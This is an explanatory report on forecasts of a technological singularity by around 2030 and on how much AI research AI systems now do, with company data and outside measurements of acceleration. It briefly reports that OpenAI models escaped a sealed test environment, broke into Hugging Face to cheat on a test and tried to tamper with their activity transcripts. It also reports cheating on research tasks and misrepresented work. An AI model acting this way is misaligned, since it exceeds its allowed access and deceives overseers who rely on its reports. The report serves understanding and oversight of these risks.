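# Forecasts of a technological singularity by around 2030, and whether AI that builds AI threatens humanity

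## What is meant by a singularity, an intelligence explosion and recursive self-improvement

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which people can no longer predict or control technological change. In the version most relevant to AI, the cause is a feedback loop in which AI systems become good enough to build better AI systems, which are then even better at building their successors. Progress speeds up until years of advances happen in months or less. This speed-up is called an intelligence explosion. Some forecasters expect one by about 2030, and some of them think people could lose control of the result.

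The idea of a singularity is more than sixty years old, but for most of that time it was discussed mainly by science fiction writers, futurists and a few mathematicians. In 2026 people who run large technology companies began to talk about it in the present tense. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several examples. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, was more careful and placed humanity "in the foothills". The Collisons also admitted that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", which seems fair, since people use it for several different events. The same forecast can be bold or almost trivial depending on which event is meant.

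### How an AI model is made

Most of the AI systems in this debate are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine what such a network does.

Researchers start with an idea, such as a new layout for the network or a better way to choose its training data. They (or, increasingly, an AI system working for them) write the code and test the idea in small experiments, because testing every idea at full size would cost too much. The ideas that work go into a training run, in which tens of thousands of specialist chips process a vast amount of data. The training program, rather than a person, sets the weights, adjusting them repeatedly to improve the network's output. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter stress in the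 University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that a model does not learn while it runs, and that making it smarter takes another training run. "AI research" here means all of this work, from ideas and code to experiments, data and training.

Compute is computing power. AI companies use it to train models (training compute), try out ideas (experimental compute) and run finished models (inference compute). More training compute usually produces a more capable model, but so do better methods. Better methods increase algorithmic efficiency, which means that a developer needs less training compute to reach a given level of capability. If a new method matches the capability of last year's best model with half the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled.

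Better methods can speed up the feedback loop sooner than more compute can. New chips need factories and power supplies that take years to build, whereas a company can use a better method on the chips it already owns. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses a simple formula from recent models of the process, in which the amount of AI labour available for research equals the compute devoted to it multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses that compute. An AI system that finds a way to run AI researchers on half the compute therefore doubles the research labour available from the same chips.

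### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later quoted this passage at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

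Good's proviso was only that the machine might be willing to tell people how to control it, not that they would know how themselves. He was blunter in an earlier report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), where he wrote that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He concluded that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

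"Unquestionably" is also too strong. A machine that can design a better machine may manage only a slightly better one, and the next improvement may be harder to find. Current versions of the argument have the same gap, but they assume less than Good did. He began with a machine that outdoes everyone at everything, but AI that is good at AI research may be enough to start the loop.

Vinge accepted Good's account of the runaway but complained that Good had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that people could no more use an ultraintelligent machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person. For Vinge, the singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and a superhumanly intelligent computer is only one of four routes to it. The others are large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people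 and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

Vinge argues by analogy that any of these would change everything. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can run through "what if" scenarios in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such scenarios much faster than humans would open a similar gap. Vinge admitted to having nothing better than an analogy for what would follow.

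Vinge based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and would be surprised if the event came "before 2005 or after 2030". Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept to that window. The 1993 essay also describes how the forecast could fail. If people could not automate hardware design, hardware improvement would level off, and the world would have some very powerful machines but no runaway.

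The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the word "singularity" famous with a 2005 book and repeated his forecast in 2024 in *The Singularity is Nearer*. He expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and become superintelligent during the 2030s. The singularity follows around 2045, when he expects people to merge with AI by extending their brains with "virtual neurons in the cloud". He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Information technologies get exponentially cheaper, he argues, because each advance makes the next one easier to design. By his count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power at the time of writing as it had in 2005, after inflation.

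AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, found it unclear why Kurzweil places the singularity in the mid-2040s when the events he predicts for the early 2030s would already be profoundly disruptive. Someone worried about losing control of AI would look at the earlier dates.

| Who | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good | A machine that far surpasses any person at all intellectual work | Before the end of the 20th century, "more probable than not" |
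| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence, by any of four routes | 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil | Superintelligence | 2030s |
| Kurzweil | People merge with AI (Kurzweil's "Singularity") | Around 2045 |

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In one sense, a singularity is a point beyond which people cannot predict the future. Vinge called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and reported that science fiction writers were already running into "an opaque wall across the future". Where this point lies depends on how far ahead people can foresee, as well as on the technology. Kurzweil also chose the word to convey that people cannot comprehend the change, but he expects them to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

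"Singularity" can also mean a runaway speed-up, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and Vinge also describes it, as "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Unlike a limit to prediction, a speed-up is something researchers can try to measure. "Intelligence explosion" is a clearer term for it than "singularity".

In the mathematical sense, a singularity occurs when a quantity grows without bound before a finite date. If the capability of AI, measured on some scale, doubles every year, it grows exponentially but remains finite at every date. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before (a year, six months, three months and so on), the times add up to two years, so infinitely many doublings would fit in before the two-year mark. Ord points out an intermediate case that recent modelling has neglected,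 in which growth is faster than exponential but capability still remains finite at every date. This happens when the doublings take a year, then a half, a third and a quarter of a year and so on, because the sum of those times grows without limit.

Ord is "not sure" that anybody in the field expects a real infinity. Modellers typically assume that their equations will stop matching reality before the critical date, just as exponential growth in nature usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve. Kurzweil calls the word "singularity" a metaphor and does not expect rates of change to become infinite either. The fact that nothing real grows forever does not refute a forecast of a singularity by 2030, because AI could advance through a very large range of capabilities while the model fits, even if that time is short.

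A future could easily fit one of these meanings without fitting another. Steady exponential growth, with no runaway, could take the world beyond what anyone can foresee. AI progress could also run at several times its present pace for a while, and people could still measure it closely and predict it fairly well.

Human-level AI and superintelligence are levels of ability, which makes them different from all three of these terms. Human-level AI roughly matches people across intellectual work, and superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly all of it. In principle the world could reach either one slowly. Another milestone is the full automation of AI research, when AI systems can do every task in AI research at least as well as people and at no greater cost. An AI system might reach that milestone while it is still poor at law or plumbing. Two people who give dates near 2030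 may be predicting different events, so similar dates don't necessarily mean that they agree.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, which then make further improvements. Sources differ widely on how much human help the term allows. Ord uses it "very inclusively", for everything from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it. His definition also covers an AI system that builds an entirely new one, and loops in which the gains soon stop. By that definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago, when AI helped find better methods for training neural networks.

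In news coverage, "recursive self-improvement" usually means something closer to the far end of that range. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines "full" recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. The industry had not reached that point in August 2026, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Readers therefore learn very little from a claim that recursive self-improvement "has started" unless it includes the share of the work people still do.

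### Are we already in the singularity?

In an interview released by the podcast *Relentless* on July 25, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the remark alongside OpenAI's disclosure days earlier that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a test.

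Riemer and Peter, the University of Sydney researchers, answered no within a week. They say the term has a precise meaning, which requires that a system improve itself repeatedly and that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence. They argue that today's models meet neither condition. The model learned nothing from breaking into Hugging Face, its weights did not change, and such models still improve only within training or engineering loops that people start. They also think it makes no sense to ask whether machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, because the two cannot be ranked on a single scale.

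Their definition is stricter than Vinge's, although they credit it to him. In his 1993 essay, Vinge defines the singularity as the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and expects repeated self-improvement to follow from it. The point about fixed weights is correct, but a model that never changes can still do much of the work of building its successor, and that is the loop most forecasters care about. The remaining objection is that humans are still involved, and their role was certainly large in mid-2026. If, as the ladder argument holds, nobody can say whether machines exceed human intelligence, then nobody can say that they fall short of it either. One way around this is to measure how well AI does particular kinds of work, above all AI research, instead of trying to measure its intelligence.

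Altman, for one, was using "singularity" much more loosely. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman had written that "the singularity happens bit by bit", along "one smooth curve", and had called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". On this view there is no threshold to cross, so almost any year of fast progress would qualify, and it is hard to see what observation could count against it. Altman's wording has also changed. According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), Altman said in another podcast, released on December 6, 2026, that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Altman also spoke there of pushing "the button on full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people, and wanted limits on how fast and how far it may go. Altman, too, therefore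 treats the full loop as something that lies ahead, and the disagreement with the Sydney researchers is largely about what "singularity" means.

Others who say the singularity has begun mean different things by it. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had begun. He meant that AI is speeding up science so much that people struggle to keep up, and he cited solutions to old mathematical problems and a nearly tenfold rise in the code that Anthropic's researchers produce (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). The Collisons' evidence was commercial. Kahn reports that the number of companies formed through Stripe's incorporation service more than doubled, and that new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year. Clark's examples bear on whether AI can do research, but Stripe's figures would look much the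 same if AI were simply a very useful tool for small businesses.

### The argument in four premises

Without the disputed word, the case for expecting an intelligence explosion soon, and for fearing it, comes down to four claims:

1. AI will soon be able to do AI research.
2. This will make progress accelerate, and the acceleration will not fade.
3. It could happen by about 2030.
4. The outcome could escape human control.

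One of these premises can be false while others are true. If AI takes over AI research but each new improvement is much harder to find than the last, premise 1 is true and premise 2 is false. Premises 1, 2 and 4 could also all be true with a date of 2045 or later, which would leave people more time to prepare. The sections below test the premises in order.

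## How much of the work of building AI is now done by AI

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the code at leading AI companies and ran many of the experiments. People still set the research priorities and decided which models to train. The first premise, that AI can do AI research, is therefore much closer to true for some parts of the work than for others.

The main stages of building AI are choosing a question, designing experiments, writing code, running and debugging it, interpreting the results and deciding what to train. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI drew up a much more detailed list of these tasks because O*NET, the standard catalogue of American occupations, was too vague for tracking automation. OpenAI now uses Epoch's list to classify what its own AI systems do.

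Most of the figures below come from Anthropic and OpenAI, since outsiders can see very little of what happens inside these companies. Both sell the systems they measure, so it matters exactly what each figure counts.

### Writing code

AI does a larger share of the coding than of any other work involved in building AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged (approved and added to its shared codebase) in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, just before Anthropic released Claude Code. Claude Code is an agent, an AI system that works through a task in many steps and uses tools, for example to run programs. Before its release, engineers mostly copied short snippets out of a chatbot. The 80% covers only merged code, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include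 scripts and experimental code.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, suggests two possible reasons for the gap, which Anthropic's internal data could help to check. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. It may also speed people up more than twentyfold on minor code that they would never have written before, and that is worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code.

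Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. Claude also checks proposed code changes for bugs. When Anthropic reviewed past incidents on its Claude website, it found that such a check would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. People still review code too, but they can't keep up with the amount now submitted.

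Google describes its use of AI more loosely. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company as saying it uses AI "in almost all work that involves writing code or configuration", to degrees that vary with the task.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Heavy use doesn't guarantee results, though, since an agent can run all day on an idea that doesn't work.

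### Running experiments and fixing them

Once someone has set a clear goal, AI is very good at running experiments to reach it. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, so real training runs would not go 52 times as fast. The comparisons between models and with a skilled person are more useful than the size of the speedup.

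Much of daily research is troubleshooting, and here too AI has taken over work that people did a year earlier. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the one responsible. It confirmed a fix in about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has ended its sessions.

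On the most open-ended tasks, Claude Code succeeded in 76% of sessions at Anthropic in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because a separate Claude judged whether each session had succeeded without corrections, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month. In OpenAI's data from six months of 2026, people still stepped in to help agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

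Some debugging is still too hard for AI. OpenAI tests its models on debugging problems from research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, fails some problems that experienced researchers can solve, though the researchers may need hours or days.

### Choosing the next experiment

Running an experiment well is of little use if it was the wrong experiment to run. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and read the results correctly. Anthropic says people are still ahead of AI in this area.

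Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested the part of research taste that comes after someone has picked the problem. They wrote eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and kept them secret so that models could not learn the answers in advance. The model being tested only describes experiments. A separate coding agent, the same one every time, writes and runs all the code and reports back, and the model then decides what to try next. A run ends after 40 hours of computing on one high-end Nvidia chip, or after five days.

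The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same budget and coding agent, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was used as the standard for comparison.

The main score is the compute an expert needs to reach a certain result divided by the compute the model needs. If the expert takes 20 hours on the chip and the model takes 10, the model scores 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the 20 models, at 2.3, and its run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 could be slightly or much better than the experts. The score of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

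Jaffe and Sherburn also found a much less dramatic trend in the same experiment. When they compared the quality of the final results, ignoring how much compute each run had used, they found a doubling every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Models have quickly become better at reaching a good result early, but their final results have improved at the old pace. The tasks were also designed to be easy to check and to give quick feedback. TasteVal is good evidence that AI can choose experiments well within a defined problem, but it doesn't show whether AI can find worthwhile problems itself.

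Anthropic compared the judgement of AI models and human researchers in real research sessions. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed several models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session had turned out judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

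It is easier to improve on a researcher's decision when that decision was a mistake, so Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% in the first test is still meaningful, because the models faced the same moments. But these results suggest that a researcher who let Claude overrule every decision would have lost many good ones.

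### Automating whole projects

A few AI systems have carried research from hypothesis to result. The most impressive case is probably Anthropic's *Automated weak-to-strong researcher* (April 2026), in which a group of Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Methods are scored by how much they close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. If those were 60% and 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap.

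Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. Anthropic reports that the agents, which proposed and tested hypotheses and shared their findings with each other, recovered 97%. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours, around ten times what two people would work in a normal week, and used about $18,000 of compute. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic puts into production, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, and a large AI company could afford many projects at $18,000 each.

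According to Chan and colleagues, the system described in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have a lower bar than the conferences that host them, so the paper's acceptance is evidence that a machine can complete every step of the research, but not that it can do so as well as a leading laboratory.

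*PostTrainBench* (Rank and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do one part of model-building called post-training, the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Chan and colleagues cite it and other measurements to support their conclusion that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days. In 2023, the best systems were limited to tasks that take a few seconds.

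An agent from the company Weco spent eight days, unattended, rebuilding its own research harness, the software around a model that organises its work. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) quotes Weco's claim that this was "the first experimental evidence of consistent recursive self-improvement". The result may well count as such under Ord's inclusive definition. But the agent rebuilt only the harness, and most of the cost and difficulty of building AI lie in training new models.

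### Cheating and misreported work

Automated research is only useful if people can trust its reports. Chan and colleagues list cheating on tasks, disobeying instructions and misrepresenting work among weaknesses of today's systems. In the Hugging Face break-in, the OpenAI agents involved also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. A false result can do more damage than a failed experiment, because other researchers or agents may build on it before anyone notices.

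Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor check every TasteVal submission for cheating, and they reviewed by hand whatever it flagged. The most common violation, found in a third of the invalid submissions, was training on the validation data, which the rules reserved for checking progress. The auditor flagged no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is encouraging, but the auditor was based on Opus 5.5 and may share some of that model's blind spots. It also had the task rules and full logs, whereas in open-ended research it is often unclear what would count as cheating.

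### Choosing the questions and deciding what to train

At OpenAI, people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that every category grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of the total. This measure probably understates any part AI plays in planning because it counts tokens, which are small pieces of text, and a decision to drop a project may take one sentence while the project's code runs to thousands of lines.

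Anthropic found that Claude Code users make about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

The most informative company figure is the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Favaro and Wright, September 2026) reports that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. This is a much stricter measure than the share of code AI writes, because an engineer can closely direct Claude through a change in which Claude writes every line. AI could therefore write over 80% of Anthropic's code while people stayed closely involved in about three quarters of the research work. In an earlier Anthropic staff survey, most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

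Going from 1% to 26% in five months is extremely fast. But assuming that this pace will continue would be risky, because people presumably handed over the easiest work first.

METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar conclusion after examining Anthropic's research for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the conclusion.

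Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, expect the human share to keep shrinking. They think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it happens mainly on computers and has many clear measures of success. AI companies also know their own workflows better than anyone else's, and whoever automates the work first gains a large advantage over competitors. The group takes seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it reported that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction.

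### Why a share of the work is not a share of the progress

If AI does 80% of the work in a project ten times as fast as before, and the other 20% takes as long as it did, the project needs 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of the original time and goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project could go at most five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it with code review. OpenAI expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on whatever is hardest to automate. Compute may also become a tighter limit.

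The percentages also don't show changes in what people choose to do. In Anthropic's staff survey, 27% of the work done with Claude was work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, which the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned anyone to this for four years, so although the more reliable software is valuable, the fixes did not free up four years of someone's time for research.

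Anthropic replies that the part still left to people may matter less than it seems. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. This is a reasonable description of much AI research, and a person who directs many agents can get more done.

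But judgement affects the value of all the work that follows from it. In TasteVal's terms, someone who chooses experiments twice as well reaches the same result in half the time on the same chip. If researchers choose experiments less carefully because they have ten times as many agents to direct, much of the extra labour will be wasted.

Measuring how quickly the models themselves improve is more informative. METR tried this at Anthropic and estimated that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

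## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Anthropic has been improving its models faster since late 2025, and AI assistance is probably a large part of the reason. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the company's compute and staff, which grew at the same time. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

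Measures of activity, such as lines of code or the hours that agents run, don't settle the question either, because speed here means how soon a better model arrives. Steady growth in an input also can't explain a change of pace. Anthropic's compute was already growing very fast before late 2025, so it could explain an acceleration only if it started to grow faster still or if more of it went into research. The same is true of hiring.

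### Timing programmers with and without AI

To isolate the effect of AI, METR ran a trial in early 2025 that randomly allowed or forbade open-source software developers to use it on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%), but the developers thought, on average, that AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools, but it cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and the developers who gain most from AI have the least reason to accept low pay for working without it. Timing also became unreliable because some developers now ran several agents at once, and there is no obvious way to divide an hour among tasks done in parallel. The raw results gave some evidence of a speed-up. By February, METR (2026) thought that newer models probably made developers faster, but that a trial of this design could no longer measure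 by how much.

The 19% figure is out of date, since the tools have improved enormously. But the developers' misjudgement is still relevant, because AI companies ask their own staff much the same question. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive. For the next model, Mythos Preview, the average answer was four times. By October 2026 it was about 12 times for the best internal model, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). That last figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

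Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains how strong even the earlier claim was. Read straightforwardly, it means Anthropic would be equally happy to lose all its AI tools if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, thought a gain that large very unlikely and, according to Todd, estimated the real gain at about 1.6 times.

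METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

If staff exaggerate by about the same factor each time, the rise from two to 12 would still mean the tools became far more useful during 2026. But the polls used different methods, and staff may well exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic. Even an accurate answer would cover only the researcher's own work. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for chips, and its result may be worthless.

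### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed how fast Anthropic's models themselves were improving. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

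Most of the evidence METR could publish concerns AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single score for a model's general capability. Researchers need such an index to measure progress over several years, because any one benchmark is too hard for old models or too easy for new ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how to join many tests into one scale, using mathematics questions as the example. Epoch assumes that the probability of model *i* answering question *j* correctly is

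σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so two models that never took the same test can be placed on the same scale if other models connect their tests.

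METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. In its main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, but other methods gave different estimates.

| Version of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval of the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
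| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

As Brinsa explains, the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Points on such an index have no natural size, so a rise from 150 to 155 may be a bigger or smaller advance than a rise from 130 to 135, depending on how the analyst spaces out the hardest tasks. METR said that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data alone can't rule out the low end, where there is hardly any acceleration.

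METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would distort the comparison.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. With only public models, the data could show a single jump at Mythos Preview and ordinary progress otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that adding newer internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and makes the single-jump explanation much harder to defend. To put these models on the same timeline as released ones, METR dated each from when most Anthropic employees could start using it. However, Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch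 before late 2025, so the old pace may be unusually easy to beat. Models are also approaching the maximum score on its benchmarks.

Most of the METR team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have answers that someone can grade, and it is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work.

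That conclusion also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said publishing this evidence could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, broadly agreed with METR that AI was making the company faster, but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

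Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was accurate, but "about two" would have been more informative. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the real figure was higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold.

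### The earlier acceleration of 2024

AI progress had sped up once before, when AI did very little AI research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose 90% faster from April 2024. METR's time horizon also began to grow 40% faster in October 2024. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

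In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real or only an impression from a graph. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability: the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML. The curves ranged from a straight line, the slowest, to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date, as in a mathematical singularity.

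A flexible curve can match almost any past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted data that had not been used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the scores of early models, compared the curve's predictions with the scores of later models, then added one more data point and repeated this. Predictions up to six months ahead counted most.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines fit best overall, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Scores jumped when reasoning models appeared, then rose two to three times as fast as before. Several curves with continuing acceleration also fit well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. The data are consistent with both a single change to a faster, steady trend and progress that keeps speeding up.

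The WeirdML index showed no acceleration. Models in that test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes it easier to use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct results. Progress in other fields may have been slower.

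AI assistance can hardly have caused the 2024 acceleration, since Claude still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's merged code at the start of 2025. A new way of training models is a much better explanation. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic would be in addition to the 2024 acceleration, because METR's comparison period began in March 2024. But it could in principle also have come from people finding another very productive method. A faster-rising index therefore isn't enough to show that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

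### How much of the credit belongs to AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, although it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. The estimate is a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view of the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

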